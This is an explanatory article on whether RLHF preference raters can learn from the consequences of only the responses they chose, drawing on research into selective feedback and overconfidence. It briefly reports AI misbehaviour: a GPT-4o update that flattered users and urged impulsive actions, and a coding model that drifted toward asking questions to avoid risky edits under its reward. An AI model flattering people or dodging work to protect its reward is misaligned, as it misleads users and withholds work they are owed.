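# Whether preference raters can learn from the consequences of only the responses they chose

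## What do preference raters see before and after they choose?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems on people's judgments of their outputs. Developers use it mainly on large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, and mainly for qualities that nobody can write down as a formula, such as helpfulness. The data usually consists of comparisons, in which someone reads two responses to the same request and says which is better. A preference rater is a person or AI model that makes such comparisons for training or evaluation. The response the rater prefers is the chosen response, and the other is the rejected response.

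Many raters never find out the results of their choices. Those who do usually find out only about the response they chose, because nobody uses the one they rejected. It is not obvious that people can learn to choose better from this evidence, and it is quite possible that they only become more confident.

### From a choice to a trained model

Suppose an online shop sometimes charges customers twice for one order. An engineer asks an AI coding assistant for a fix and gets two patches, or small sets of code changes. Patch A disables the payment button after one click. Patch B makes the server refuse to charge for an order number it has already billed. The engineer reads both, prefers A because it is shorter, and merges only A into the code the shop runs, so nobody ever runs B.

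RLHF turns many thousands of choices like this one into a training signal. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook, divides the work into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow requests. They then collect comparisons and fit a reward model to them. The reward model is usually a language model too, with its last layer replaced by one that outputs a single score for the response. Developers adjust it to score chosen responses above rejected ones as reliably as possible. In the last step, the language model writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. Developers usually add a penalty for drifting far from the starting model, since a heavily optimized language model can learn to produce responses that score well only because the reward model misjudges them.

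The standard link between choices and scores is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons that dates from 1952:

P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), describes a model in which every response has a reward that nobody observes, and a rater's choice is a noisy sign of which reward is higher. If the rewards of responses A and B, r_A and r_B, are equal, the rater picks A half the time. If r_A is one point higher, the rater picks A about 73% of the time, and if it is three points higher, about 95%. Comparisons can reveal only the difference between the rewards, because adding ten points to both leaves every probability unchanged.

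A choice between two working patches and a choice between two broken ones can produce the same data. Lambert notes that the chosen answer is often not correct, only better than the alternative on screen. The formula also treats a bad choice as a random slip. Random slips average out over many raters, but shared mistakes don't. If most engineers like short patches, and short patches break more often, the fitted reward will favor short patches, and nothing in the comparisons would reveal the error.

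### A comparison as a forecast

A rater can judge a poem by reading it, but most of what matters about a patch happens after somebody merges it. The engineer who prefers A is assuming that the double charges come from impatient customers clicking twice. A will fail if they come from browsers that resend a request over a bad connection, and B will fail if the shop issues a new order number with every click. The engineer can't tell from the patches what causes the double charges or how the shop issues order numbers.

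*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) argues that the value of an AI system's answer, such as advice or a plan, often depends on what happens after the user acts on it, so a rating given immediately, called a foresight rating, relies on a prediction. A hindsight rating is given after the rater has seen a real or simulated consequence.

Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026) take the idea further in *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* and use it to challenge the usual reading of Bradley–Terry. They argue that people who judge unfinished reasoning imagine where it is heading and compare it with what the writer could have done instead. A rater may therefore prefer a step that has achieved nothing so far, but would reverse that preference if they expected a bad ending. On this view, scoring the step by its immediate reward misreads the rater. Models trained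 on this alternative reading improved in their experiments, but that is only indirect evidence of how raters think, for which they rely on older work in cognitive psychology. Still, the claim that raters forecast seems hard to dispute for code.

Raters judge a patch partly on what they can see, such as clear comments and consistent style, and partly on what they expect the patch to do. A single click records both without separating them.

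### Three feedback conditions

What a rater learns afterwards falls under one of three conditions.

| Condition | What the engineer learns about the patches | Who is usually in it |
|---|---|---|
| No outcome feedback | Nothing after the choice | Contracted raters; most AI judges |
| Chosen-only feedback | Whether A stopped the double charges | Users who act on an answer; engineers who merge one patch |
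| Full feedback | Whether A stopped them, and whether B did or would have | Raters who see both patches tested |

Paid raters mostly work without feedback on outcomes. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a recent project by the chip maker NVIDIA in which over 6,400 annotators in 77 countries and regions judged more than 40,000 pairs of responses. Three to five people judged each pair independently, on a six-step scale from "much better" for one response to "much better" for the other, and each wrote a justification of 10 to 50 words. Those who judged code needed work experience in software engineering. They could search the web but could not use language models.

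The team checked the quality of the choices carefully, using agreement between raters. It kept the three closest ratings of each pair and discarded the pair if even those were more than two points apart. Agreement was 0.89 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, which Wang and colleagues credit partly to this filtering. The procedure has no step in which someone uses a preferred response and reports back. Agreement is a reasonable check against carelessness, but it doesn't rule out a shared mistake, such as three experienced engineers agreeing on patch A when all of them are wrong about the browsers.

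The large AI companies publish less about what raters see. Anthropic states in its training notice that human reviewers evaluate several responses to a prompt for quality, helpfulness, safety and accuracy. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 lists "preference selection" among the tasks of its crowd workers. The company does not say there whether these workers ever learn what a response led to.

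Language models called AI judges now do part of this work in place of people, though how large a part is unclear. According to Lambert, academic studies find that AI-made preference data works about as well as human data, while the leading laboratories still treat human data as a competitive advantage. An AI judge normally compares each pair of responses separately, and its parameters don't change between pairs. An outcome can therefore affect its later verdicts only if a developer trains it on that outcome or includes a record of it in the prompt.

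Paid raters don't see the consequences of their choices, with one mild exception. In a long conversation, a rater may choose a response at every turn, and the conversation usually continues from the chosen one. The rater then gets a very small amount of chosen-only feedback, because they see a little of where the chosen response led but not where the other would have led.

An ordinary user who follows an AI system's travel plan learns only how that trip went. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a browser extension that asks people to rate a chatbot's answer immediately, then again after an email suggests that they have acted on it. In a two-week trial, eight participants rated 71 conversations twice, on average 44 hours apart. Forty of the trust ratings changed, 32 of them downward. These results are only suggestive, because the sample was small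 and most of the conversations captured were about homework. The email also doesn't establish that the participant acted on the answer or saw any result. Still, participants did revise their first impressions, and the only new information they could use concerned the answer they had received.

Companies can train on the same one-sided record. Cursor, which makes a code editor, uses its users' behavior to update its coding model, Composer. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that a new version can go out as often as every five hours. In a comparison on live users, the retrained model's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. Both results are early signs of what happened only to edits the model actually made. Users typically respond within an hour, but a shop may need weeks to notice that it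 is still charging some people twice.

This kind of record also had a gap in Composer's training. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, and code it never wrote could not lower that reward, so training pushed it toward asking clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Jackson and colleagues noticed that the rate of edits was falling and changed the reward.

Users can give product feedback without seeing any consequences of an answer. A thumbs-up records that a user liked one answer, often with no second answer in view, but not whether the answer served them well. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 says that chats users report through thumbs and feedback buttons may go into training. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how such approval can mislead. In April 2025 the company released a GPT-4o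 update trained partly on a new reward signal from thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. Small user trials, which drew on thumbs and side-by-side preferences among other measures, had looked good. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions, and OpenAI began withdrawing it within days. The company thinks the thumbs data probably contributed, together with other changes.

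Full feedback is rare outside tasks that a computer can check. An engineer could run the shop's automated tests on both patches before merging either. Lambert describes developers building comparisons directly from such checks, for instance by pairing a correct answer to a mathematics problem with an incorrect one. But checks can miss problems. Both patches might pass every test, and one might still fail on a slow mobile connection. For a medical decision or a job offer, no one can live through both options, so the outcome of the rejected one has to come from an estimate or from other people's experience.

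### Better choices, more confidence, better calibration

To tell whether a rater has learned anything, we need to define a right choice. A patch succeeds if it stops the double charges for a month and breaks nothing else. If both patches would succeed, or neither would, it makes no difference which one the engineer merges. A pair is decisive if exactly one response would succeed, and choice accuracy is the share of decisive pairs in which the rater picks that response. Choosing by coin toss gives an accuracy of about 50%.

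A rater's confidence could be an answer to "How likely is it that your patch works?" or to "If only one of these patches works, how likely is it that you picked it?" Confidence in one's choosing is an answer to the second question. A quiet month after merging A is direct evidence about the first question but much weaker evidence about the second, since B might have given the shop an equally quiet month.

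Calibration is agreement between how sure a rater is and how often the rater is right. For a well-calibrated rater, choices made with 80% confidence turn out right 80% of the time, and likewise at every other level. Take an engineer who starts out right on 60 of 100 decisive pairs and is 60% sure on each of them. A year of feedback could leave that engineer in several places:

| Right on 100 decisive pairs | Confidence on each pair | What has changed |
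|---|---|---|
| 70 | 70% | Chooses better and is still well calibrated |
| 60 | 80% | Chooses no better and is now overconfident by 20 points |
| 70 | 90% | Chooses better and is overconfident by 20 points |
| 60 | 60% | Nothing |

The third row is easy to overlook. Choices can improve while calibration gets worse, if confidence rises faster than skill. Calibration can also improve when choices don't. For example, an engineer who chose correctly 60% of the time and lowered their confidence from 80% to 60% would have learned something useful about their own accuracy.

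Existing rating data does not clearly separate the size of a difference between responses from the rater's certainty about it. Raters using the NVIDIA scale mark how much better one response is, which mixes the two. Raters from the contractor Scale AI gave mostly firm verdicts, clustered around "better". Raters from another contractor, Translated, who judged the non-English pairs, stayed close to the middle. Wang and colleagues suggest that Scale AI may train its raters to give stronger judgments, or that the non-English prompts were easier and the responses closer in quality. The ratings alone don't show which group's confidence was better founded. Finding out would require a record of how often each group was right on decisive pairs, and identifying those pairs requires the outcomes of both the chosen and rejected responses.

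## Why can good results from chosen responses hide bad choices?

An engineer who picks patches at random could still find that nearly all the merged ones work, if the assistant is good enough or a colleague quietly fixes whatever breaks. An engineer with those results will probably feel like a good judge of patches, and may be one, but the results alone don't show it.

Psychologists worked out most of this problem long before anyone compared AI responses. Many studies had found that experts and laypeople were poor at judgment, and in some clinical settings their predictions had no validity at all, yet people remained very confident in their own judgment. In a 1978 article in *Psychological Review*, Einhorn and Hogarth attributed this confidence to the kind of feedback people get when they act on their judgments.

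### The cells a decision maker never sees

In the standard example, a manager interviews 100 applicants, 60 of whom would do the job well, and hires 20. Suppose the manager's judgment is worthless, so the 20 hires are effectively random.

| | Would do well | Would do badly |
|---|---|---|
| Hired | 12 (visible) | 8 (visible) |
| Rejected | 48 (hidden) | 32 (hidden) |

The manager sees 12 of 20 hires do well, which is 60%. Judging those choices also requires the success rate among the 80 applicants who weren't hired, 48 of whom would have done well, also 60%. Griffin explains in *Intuitive Judgment and the Evaluation of Evidence* that evidence for a relationship requires all four cells of the table, because it depends on comparing the success rates with and without the thing being tested. People find this comparison unnatural and tend to count the hits even when they have all the numbers,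 and the manager has numbers only for the hires.

In a later review, *Behavioral Decision Theory*, Einhorn and Hogarth (1981) name three features of the task that can combine to produce good results despite poor judgment. The most obvious is the base rate. If 90 of the 100 applicants would do well, the manager whose judgment is worthless can still expect 18 of the 20 hires to succeed.

The selection ratio is the share of applicants the manager accepts. Lowering it raises the success rate of a manager with even a little skill, but not of one whose judgment is worthless. Suppose 60 of the 100 applicants would do well, the manager's impressions correlate 0.3 with later performance, and both follow a bell curve. Hiring the top half then gives a success rate of about 69%, and hiring only the top tenth gives about 79%, even though the manager's judgment is the same in both cases.

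Selection itself can also change the outcome, which is called the treatment effect. If the company trains its new hires well, and the training helps half of the eight who would have done badly to succeed, the manager with worthless judgment sees 16 of 20 succeed. Einhorn and Hogarth give the example of a waiter who believes he can tell which customers will tip generously. He gives those customers better service, and they tip more because of it, which confirms his prediction.

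*The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments* (Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer, 2015) retells a case from the medical writer Lewis Thomas. An early twentieth-century physician in New York became known for diagnosing typhoid fever before anyone else could. He made his diagnoses by feeling patients' tongues, and he was always right because his hands carried the disease from one patient to the next.

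Einhorn and Hogarth built a formal model that combined such features with the validity of the judgment. They found that people could become and stay overconfident in poor judgment under a wide range of conditions. The model treats good outcomes as reinforcement, so it shows how unwarranted confidence could grow, but not how often it does.

Selectors rarely have to admit people they rejected, so they rarely see how those people would have done. In 1979, however, the Texas legislature made the University of Texas Medical School at Houston admit 50 more applicants, whom the school had first rejected largely on impressions from unstructured interviews. *Belief in the Unstructured Interview* (2021) opens with this case and concludes that such impressions can inspire confidence even when the interviews are useless.

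### From applicants to pairs

A preference rater faces a small version of the hiring problem with every pair. The rater always "hires" one response and "rejects" the other, so the selection ratio stays at one half, but the base rate and the treatment effect can still vary a lot.

Suppose 80% of the assistant's patches would work, and the two patches in a pair succeed or fail independently of each other. Both would work in 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of pairs, and neither would in 4%. The remaining 32% of pairs are decisive. The engineer sees a success whenever both patches would work, and also in the decisive pairs where they pick the right one. If p is the base rate and q is choice accuracy, then:

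visible success rate = p² + 2p(1 − p)q = 0.64 + 0.32q

An engineer who guesses (q = 0.5) sees 80% of merges succeed, while a perfect judge sees 96%. An engineer who picks the wrong patch in every decisive pair still sees 64% succeed, and could easily keep believing their choices are mostly fine.

If the perfect judge has a worse assistant, with a base rate of 30%, the formula becomes 0.09 + 0.42q, and the visible success rate is only 51%. Judged by results alone, this engineer looks much worse than someone who chooses between the better assistant's patches by coin toss.

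A visible success rate of 80% is in fact compatible with any choice accuracy at all:

| Base rate | Choice accuracy that gives 80% visible success |
|---|---|
| 55.3% | 100% |
| 60% | 92% |
| 70% | 74% |
| 80% | 50% |
| 85% | 30% |
| 89.4% | 0% |

Engineers can't tell how accurate their choices were from the success rate of the patches they chose unless they also know the base rate, which is the share of all candidate patches that work. They usually don't know it, because finding out would mean running the patches nobody picked.

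Even a known base rate leaves the signal weak. The formula can also be written like this:

visible success rate = base rate + decisive share × (q − 0.5)

With a base rate of 80%, raising choice accuracy from 60% to 70% raises the visible success rate from 83.2% to 86.4%. Over 100 merges, chance alone typically moves the visible rate by three or four points, so an engineer could get better at choosing over a year and have no way of noticing it.

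The assumption of independence is also doubtful. Two patches from the same model for the same bug will often succeed or fail together, since some bugs are easy and others are hard. If the correlation between their outcomes is 0.5, only 16% of pairs are decisive, and the visible success rate can range from 72% to 88%. If every choice were correct, an engineer who knew the base rate but assumed independence would see an 88% success rate and calculate a choice accuracy of 75%. To calculate choice accuracy correctly, the engineer needs the share of decisive pairs as well as the base rate.

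Base rates also change, and with AI systems they mostly rise. If an engineer has a choice accuracy of 90% and an assistant has a base rate of 60%, the visible success rate is 79%. Suppose that a year later the assistant's base rate has risen to 80%, but the engineer has grown careless and now effectively chooses at random. The visible success rate is then 80%, so the results would give no sign that the engineer's choices had become worse.

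Repairs are the software version of the treatment effect, because people generally fix a merged patch that breaks something, but nobody fixes a patch that was never merged. Suppose the base rate is again 80%, the patches are independent, and colleagues repair half of the chosen patches that fail, early enough that the engineer counts them as successes. The guesser's visible success rate rises from 80% to 90%. If the engineer knows the base rate but forgets the repairs, the formula gives a choice accuracy of 81%. An engineer who is wrong on every decisive pair sees a success rate of 82%, which is higher than the 80% a guesser sees without repairs.

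### What the engineer can still learn

Feedback on only the chosen responses is good evidence of their quality. After a few hundred merges, an engineer can estimate fairly accurately how often merged patches work, which helps them decide how much to test before a release or whether the assistant is worth paying for.

The engineer can also learn which features go with failure among chosen responses. If merged patches that change only the browser code fail 30% of the time, and merged patches that change the server fail 10% of the time, the engineer has a reason to lean toward server patches in future pairs. Noticing this doesn't require seeing the outcomes of rejected patches, so people can, at least in principle, learn to choose better from feedback on only the responses they chose.

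The inference can fail because the engineer chose which patches to merge. Suppose short patches are safer, other things being equal, and the engineer prefers them. The engineer will then merge a long patch only when something else about it is outstanding, such as very thorough tests. The merged long patches will therefore have better tests and may fail no more often than the short ones, so the engineer could wrongly conclude that length makes no difference. Universities have the same problem with admission tests. Students admitted with low scores usually have exceptional strengths elsewhere, so the scores can look useless among admitted students even if they would predict success well across all applicants.

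### Kinds of response that get no second chance

To learn from features, the engineer must keep merging patches of each kind. People tend to stop choosing things that have gone badly, which makes their errors lopsided.

An engineer who overrates browser patches will merge many, see some fail, and lower their opinion. But if they underrate server patches, they will merge few or none, and nothing will happen to raise their opinion. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, call this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid will never sit on a cold one either. They suggest that ordinary learning from experience, rather than the cautious character usually assumed, could explain why people and organizations look averse to risk and resistant to change.

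A simple example shows how large the bias can be. Suppose server patches work 70% of the time, and every engineer gives up on them for good if the first one fails. Then 30% of engineers will conclude that server patches never work, while the rest keep merging them and eventually learn the true rate. In the long run, the engineers' average estimate is 49%, and none of them overestimates the rate.

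Real engineers are less drastic than this, but the bias arises even when they don't give up entirely. Denrell's *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* extends the theory to learners who merely choose an option less often when they think it is inferior. They then have a smaller sample of that option, and so less chance of finding out that they were wrong about it.

Raters who see only the results of the responses they chose can't tell from the success rate whether the rejected responses would have done better. If browser patches work 80% of the time and server patches 90%, an engineer who never merges a server patch sees a steady 80% and has no server results to compare it with.

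Preference raters have some protection because they don't control which responses they get. Sometimes both patches are server patches, and an engineer who distrusts server patches has to merge one anyway. Jehiel and Satpathy (2026), in *Learning to Choose with Categories*, show that such forced choices can gradually correct a mistaken opinion, but can also entrench it.

The economists Jehiel and Satpathy model a person who sorts options into a few categories and keeps one running average for each, based only on the options they chose. Their example is a newcomer to Paris who judges wine by region. The person usually picks the category with the higher average but occasionally picks another, so they never stop trying any category. If every option had its own average, this person would eventually learn the truth about all of them. Grouping options into categories prevents this, because the person's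 preferences affect which members of a category they try.

Suppose a third of pairs contain two browser patches, a third contain two server patches, and a third contain one of each. In mixed pairs, browser patches work 60% of the time and server patches 70%, so the engineer should favor server patches there. Now suppose same-kind pairs come up mostly for easy bugs, where either kind of patch works 90% of the time, or else mostly for hard bugs, where either kind works 30% of the time.

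| Success rate in same-kind pairs | Kind the engineer favors in mixed pairs | Record of browser patches | Record of server patches | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | Browser | 75% | 90% | The preference weakens |
| 90% | Server | 90% | 80% | The preference weakens |
| 30% | Browser | 45% | 30% | The wrong preference lasts |
| 30% | Server | 30% | 50% | The right preference lasts |

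In the first row, the browser record mixes easy wins (90%) with mixed pairs (60%), while the server record consists almost entirely of easy wins. Server patches therefore look better, and the engineer starts to switch to them. In the second row, an engineer who favors server patches starts to switch to browser patches for the same reason. The engineer ends up close to indifferent, picking the server patch in about 65% of mixed pairs. This is better than always picking the browser patch but worse than always picking the server patch.

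When same-kind pairs are hard, the favored kind benefits from the mixed pairs, while the neglected kind's record consists of hopeless bugs. The results therefore support whichever preference the engineer starts with. Jehiel and Satpathy also show that with three or more categories, opinions can cycle forever even though the options don't change.

The problem disappears in some special cases, such as when all members of a category are equally good, or when every category is available every time. For patches, the second case would mean that every pair contained one of each kind. These mathematical results apply to a very simple learner, and real engineers may notice that some bugs are harder than others and allow for it. Still, the results show that even a lot of experience won't necessarily correct bad choices by itself.

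### What disagreement between raters reveals

Computer scientists encountered the problem of missing outcomes when they tried to test algorithms against human decisions. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017) named it in *The Selective Labels Problem*. In their main example, bail, a court learns whether a defendant would return for trial only if a judge releases the defendant, so the known outcomes all come from people whom a judge considered safe enough to release.

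D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes encountering this problem while advising a microlending company as a graduate student. The company had repayment records to check for loans that a loan officer had approved but an algorithm would have refused, but it had none for loans that the officer had refused and the algorithm would have approved, because those loans were never made.

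The same problem arises when a developer wants to know whether an AI judge would choose patches better than the engineer does. Suppose the developer runs the AI judge on 100 old pairs, and it agrees with the engineer on 80 of them. Of those 80 merges, 68 worked. On the other 20 pairs, the AI judge prefers the patch that nobody ran, so its choices would have succeeded between 68 and 88 times in total. If the engineer's own choices succeeded 82 times, the AI judge could have up to 6 more successes or up to 14 fewer. D'Amour explains that for loans, too, the width of this range depends on how often the new system would accept what the old one rejected.

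Researchers can work around missing outcomes by comparing decision makers who differ in leniency. The method of Lakkaraju and colleagues applies where courts assign cases to judges at random and some judges are more lenient than others. It starts with the defendants whom the most lenient judge released. An algorithm then detains the riskiest of them until its release rate matches a stricter judge's. Researchers can now compare how often the remaining defendants fail to return to court with how often those released by the stricter judge do. No outcomes are missing, because the lenient judge released everyone whom the algorithm would release.

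Preference raters can't be lenient or strict in this sense, because each of them has to pick one response from every pair. But they do pick different ones. Suppose the shop assigns pairs to two engineers at random and merges whatever each prefers. Both engineers then face the same base rate and the same decisive share, and the base rate drops out when we subtract one visible success rate from the other:

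difference in visible success = decisive share × difference in choice accuracy

If one engineer's merges succeed 86% of the time and the other's 83%, over thousands of pairs, the first engineer chooses better, provided colleagues repair both engineers' patches equally often. Otherwise, the repairs could explain the difference. We can make this comparison without knowing the base rate, but we still won't know how good either engineer is at choosing.

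D'Amour discusses a closely related result by Ben-Michael and colleagues, who consider cases assigned at random to people working with or without AI advice. The visible outcomes are enough to identify how much the advice raises or lowers the accuracy of decisions. For an AI system that has never made live decisions, researchers can only calculate a range, but combining the outcomes from both groups narrows it. A coin flip could even replace one of the shop's two engineers, and its visible success rate would be the base rate. Randomized audits build on this idea.

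When all the raters reject the same response, comparing the raters provides no evidence about its consequences. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) proposes using the experts' consistent verdict in place of the missing outcome when there is reason to believe that the consistency comes from expertise. With preference raters, this is often in doubt. For example, experienced engineers may all have the same wrong theory about browsers, and substituting their consensus for the missing outcome would make their shared mistake look like evidence.

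The NVIDIA team discarded pairs on which raters differed widely, which makes sense for removing careless ratings. But this filter also removes pairs that split competent raters, and if someone ran the responses, those pairs would be among the most useful for finding out who chooses well.

### Missing information and false confidence

None of this forces an engineer to become overconfident. Imagine one who thinks the base rate is equally likely to be 60% or 80%, and who thinks their own choice accuracy is equally likely to be 50% or 90%. If pairs are independent, the possible combinations predict these visible success rates:

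| | Choice accuracy 50% | Choice accuracy 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate 60% | 60% | 79% |
| Base rate 80% | 80% | 93% |

Then 80 of the next 100 merges succeed. This practically rules out the combinations with success rates of 60% and 93%, and leaves the other two about equally likely. The engineer now knows quite well how often merged patches work, but should still be as unsure as at the start whether their own judgment is excellent or no better than a coin flip.

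To become overconfident, the engineer has to make a further mistake, which might be reading 80% successful merges as 80% right choices or never thinking about the rejected patches. The economist Benjamin Enke suggests in *What you see* that people may neglect selection because it doesn't occur to them to ask what they aren't being shown. Hogarth and colleagues argue that people normally assume the cases they will face match the cases they have seen, partly because this is easy. They add that even someone who knows cases are missing may not know how to correct for them. For pairs, the formulas at least show that the correction requires the base rate, the decisive share and the rate of repairs.

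Missing information and false confidence need different remedies. Reminding an overconfident engineer that rejected patches might also have worked could make the engineer better calibrated, but it would not help them pick the right patch, because the reminder contains no information about which patches work.

Understanding the problem may not be enough to solve it. Einhorn and Hogarth point out that the waiter could test his theory by giving poor service to some customers who look generous and good service to some who look stingy. If his judgment is sound, the test will cost him tips, so he may reasonably prefer not to find out. An engineer testing their own judgment this way would have to merge some patches they expected to fail.

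## Do people judge worse when they get feedback only on what they accept?

In the experiments, people who get one-sided feedback usually decide only slightly worse, and sometimes no worse. The feedback has a larger effect on how often they accept and what they believe about the cases they turned down.

Psychologists have mostly studied a simpler task than comparing two responses. Participants see one case at a time, such as a company or a job applicant, and accept or reject it. With full feedback, they learn how every case turned out. With selective feedback, which some researchers call conditional feedback, they learn the outcome only of cases they accepted. In this setup, the engineer at the online shop would read a single patch and either merge it and find out whether it works, or discard it and not find out.

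### Fewer acceptances, but no worse performance

Elwin, Juslin and colleagues (2007), in *Constructivist Coding*, tested the common worry that people who learn from such a biased sample will make worse decisions. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *Effect of Conditional Feedback on Learning*, describes their task. Sixty-four participants looked at companies on a computer and selected the ones they expected to make a profit. Each company came with four numbers between 0 and 10, such as a figure for staff size. Profit depended on a weighted sum of the four, with weights of 4, 3, 2 and 1. Half of the companies were profitable.

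Half the participants trained on 120 companies with full feedback, and the other half on 240 companies with selective feedback. Everyone then judged 60 more companies without feedback. In this test, the full-feedback group accepted 52% of the companies, close to the true share of profitable ones, while the selective-feedback group accepted only 33%. Yet Elwin and colleagues report that selective feedback did not impair performance.

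It seems odd that people could reject so many more companies and do no worse. Part of the explanation may be that the threshold for accepting can move quite far before it costs many right decisions. Suppose an engineer reads 100 patches, 50 of which would work, and forms an impression of each. The impressions follow a bell curve, and working patches score one standard deviation higher on average than failing ones. The engineer merges every patch that scores above a threshold. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the best threshold lets half of the patches through. Here is how it compares with a stricter one that lets a third through:

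| Out of 100 patches | Engineer merges half | Engineer merges a third |
|---|---|---|
| Working patches merged | 35 | 25 |
| Failing patches merged | 15 | 8 |
| Working patches discarded | 15 | 25 |
| Failing patches discarded | 35 | 42 |
| Right decisions | 70 | 67 |

The stricter engineer merges seven fewer failing patches but discards ten more working ones, making only three more mistakes overall. Whether that matters depends on how much damage each kind of mistake does. If discarding a working patch did three times as much damage as merging a failing one, the stricter threshold would raise the total damage by nearly 40%.

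This can't be the whole explanation, because people with better judgment lose more accuracy from the same shift. If working patches scored two standard deviations higher than broken ones instead of one, merging a third of all patches instead of half would lower the share of correct decisions from about 84% to 79%. In the company task, the four numbers set no upper limit on how well participants could do.

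The selective-feedback group also trained on 240 companies, twice as many as the other group. Someone who accepted half of them would see 120 outcomes, as many as the other group saw, so the design seems like a fair test of whether a biased set of outcomes teaches less than a representative set of similar size. The design doesn't show that people learn equally fast when outcomes are missing. An engineer who merges half of the patches would need to read twice as many to see as many results as someone who sees the result of every patch.

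### How people fill in missing outcomes

The participants with selective feedback accepted too few cases. If they had remembered only the outcomes they saw, they would probably have accepted more, because people accept the most promising cases and so would overestimate how often all cases succeed. For example, the engineer who merges half of the patches sees 35 of 50 succeed, and might conclude that 70% of all patches work and merge more of them.

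Elwin and colleagues think that a person who gets no feedback on a case stores the outcome they expected, which they call constructivist coding. The engineer discards a patch because it looks likely to fail, and later remembers it as a patch that failed, so discarding it seems correct. After 100 patches, the engineer remembers 35 that worked, and believes the base rate is 35% when it is really 50%.

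A model in which people treat every rejection as correct fits the data well. According to Ghaffarzadegan, it gives an acceptance rate of 34% for the selective-feedback group, compared with the actual 33%.

Henriksson, Elwin and Juslin tested the idea in more detail in three further experiments. *What is coded into memory in the absence of outcome feedback?* uses an existing theory of categorization in which people judge a new case by its similarity to cases they remember. The theory's predictions depend on what people store for cases without feedback, so the researchers could check different assumptions about storage against what participants did. The data supported constructivist coding, in which people store whichever outcome they thought most likely.

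Storing only the most likely outcome throws away a lot of information. Suppose the engineer correctly gives each of the 50 discarded patches a 30% chance of working. Each one is more likely to fail than work, so the engineer stores 50 failures, even though about 15 of the patches would have worked. Each guess is reasonable on its own, but together they make the engineer badly underestimate how many patches were good.

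Ghaffarzadegan built a simulation of how such memories could make people stricter over time. The simulated person scores each case, accepts it if the score is above a threshold, and adjusts the threshold after each apparent mistake:

change in threshold = (score of the case − threshold) / τ

Here τ (tau) sets how slowly the person adjusts the threshold. If the threshold is 0.5 and τ is 50, a case that scored 1.5 and failed raises the threshold by 0.02. A rejected case that scored −0.5 and would have succeeded lowers it by 0.02, but only if the person finds out. With full feedback, the two adjustments offset each other and the threshold settles near the best value. A person who assumes that every rejection was right never notices the mistakes that would lower the threshold, so it never falls and keeps rising as long as accepted cases keep failing.

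The simulation could reproduce the 33% acceptance rate in many ways. For example, a skilled judge who believes all of their rejections were right would accept 33% of companies, and so would a less skilled judge who believes most of theirs were right. We therefore can't infer from the rate exactly how people code their rejections. But in every version that matched the rate, the simulated person underestimated how many of the rejected companies were profitable.

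### Where selective feedback does harm

Half of the companies in the original experiment were profitable, and most earlier studies of this kind of learning had also used a base rate of 50%. *Learning to Make Selection and Detection Decisions* (Stewart, Mumpower and Holzworth, 2012) tested base rates of 20%, 50% and 80%. Participants did best with full feedback, but the difference was small after 300 training trials. *Detection and Selection Decisions with Conditional Feedback* (Holzworth, Stewart and Mumpower, 2018) tested base rates as low as 10%. Participants acted as security screeners and learned what a passenger was carrying only if they searched that passenger. Full feedback again led to better decisions, "but not by much".

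The effect on how often people accepted, or searched, depended on the base rate:

| Base rate | Experiment | Acceptances with selective feedback, compared with full feedback |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | Holzworth and colleagues | More |
| 20% | Stewart and colleagues | About the same, but people took longer to get there |
| 50% | Elwin and colleagues; Stewart and colleagues | Fewer |
| 80% | Stewart and colleagues | Fewer |

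The passenger experiment also found fewer searches at its moderate and high base rates.

Constructivist coding explains the results at 50% and 80% fairly well, but not those at 10% and 20%. The result at 20% may arise because people with full feedback already accept few cases when few are good, which leaves little room to accept even fewer. That can't explain why people accepted more at 10%, which Holzworth and colleagues describe as a more exploratory strategy. Exploring makes sense here, since a screener who searches almost nobody learns almost nothing. The researchers conclude that there may be no single explanation for the effects of base rates, and both experiments give constructivist coding only partial support.

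Stewart and colleagues also had a partial-feedback condition, in which participants presumably saw the outcomes of only some cases, regardless of what they had decided. At base rates of 50% and 80%, partial feedback was nearly as good as full feedback, while selective feedback led people to accept systematically fewer cases. If that reading is right, people became too strict because of which outcomes were missing, not how many. At a base rate of 20%, missing outcomes did slow learning, and people with partial feedback still seemed to be learning after 500 trials.

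The passenger experiment also varied the task's uncertainty, meaning how well the available information could predict the outcome. More uncertainty worsened people's judgments and the decisions they based on them on every measure, and its effect depended on the base rate and the type of feedback. This matters for raters because they often can't tell from a patch whether it will work.

People become too strict, then, at the base rates we would expect from a good AI assistant. An engineer who can reject any patch, and whose assistant writes mostly working ones, would probably reject too many, while an engineer with a very bad assistant might merge too many, at least for a while.

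### Wrong beliefs that survive experience

All of this concerns people who start a task without strong views about it, but many raters already have them. Elwin's *Living and Learning* (2012) used two experiments with a recruitment task to look at what happens when people start with a false belief.

When the task was to perform well, participants hired relatively few applicants and kept their false beliefs, but when it was to learn, they hired more, saw a more representative set of outcomes and corrected their beliefs. Participants who hired fewer people also came to believe that fewer applicants were suitable, as constructivist coding predicts.

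*Living and Learning* concludes that people respond to the evidence they see but can't adjust for how they came to see it, even when their own decisions selected it. In the hot stove effect, people keep a mistaken low opinion because they stop collecting evidence. Under constructivist coding, they also make up evidence for that opinion. An engineer who distrusts server patches and discards 20 of them may feel that they have seen 20 bad ones.

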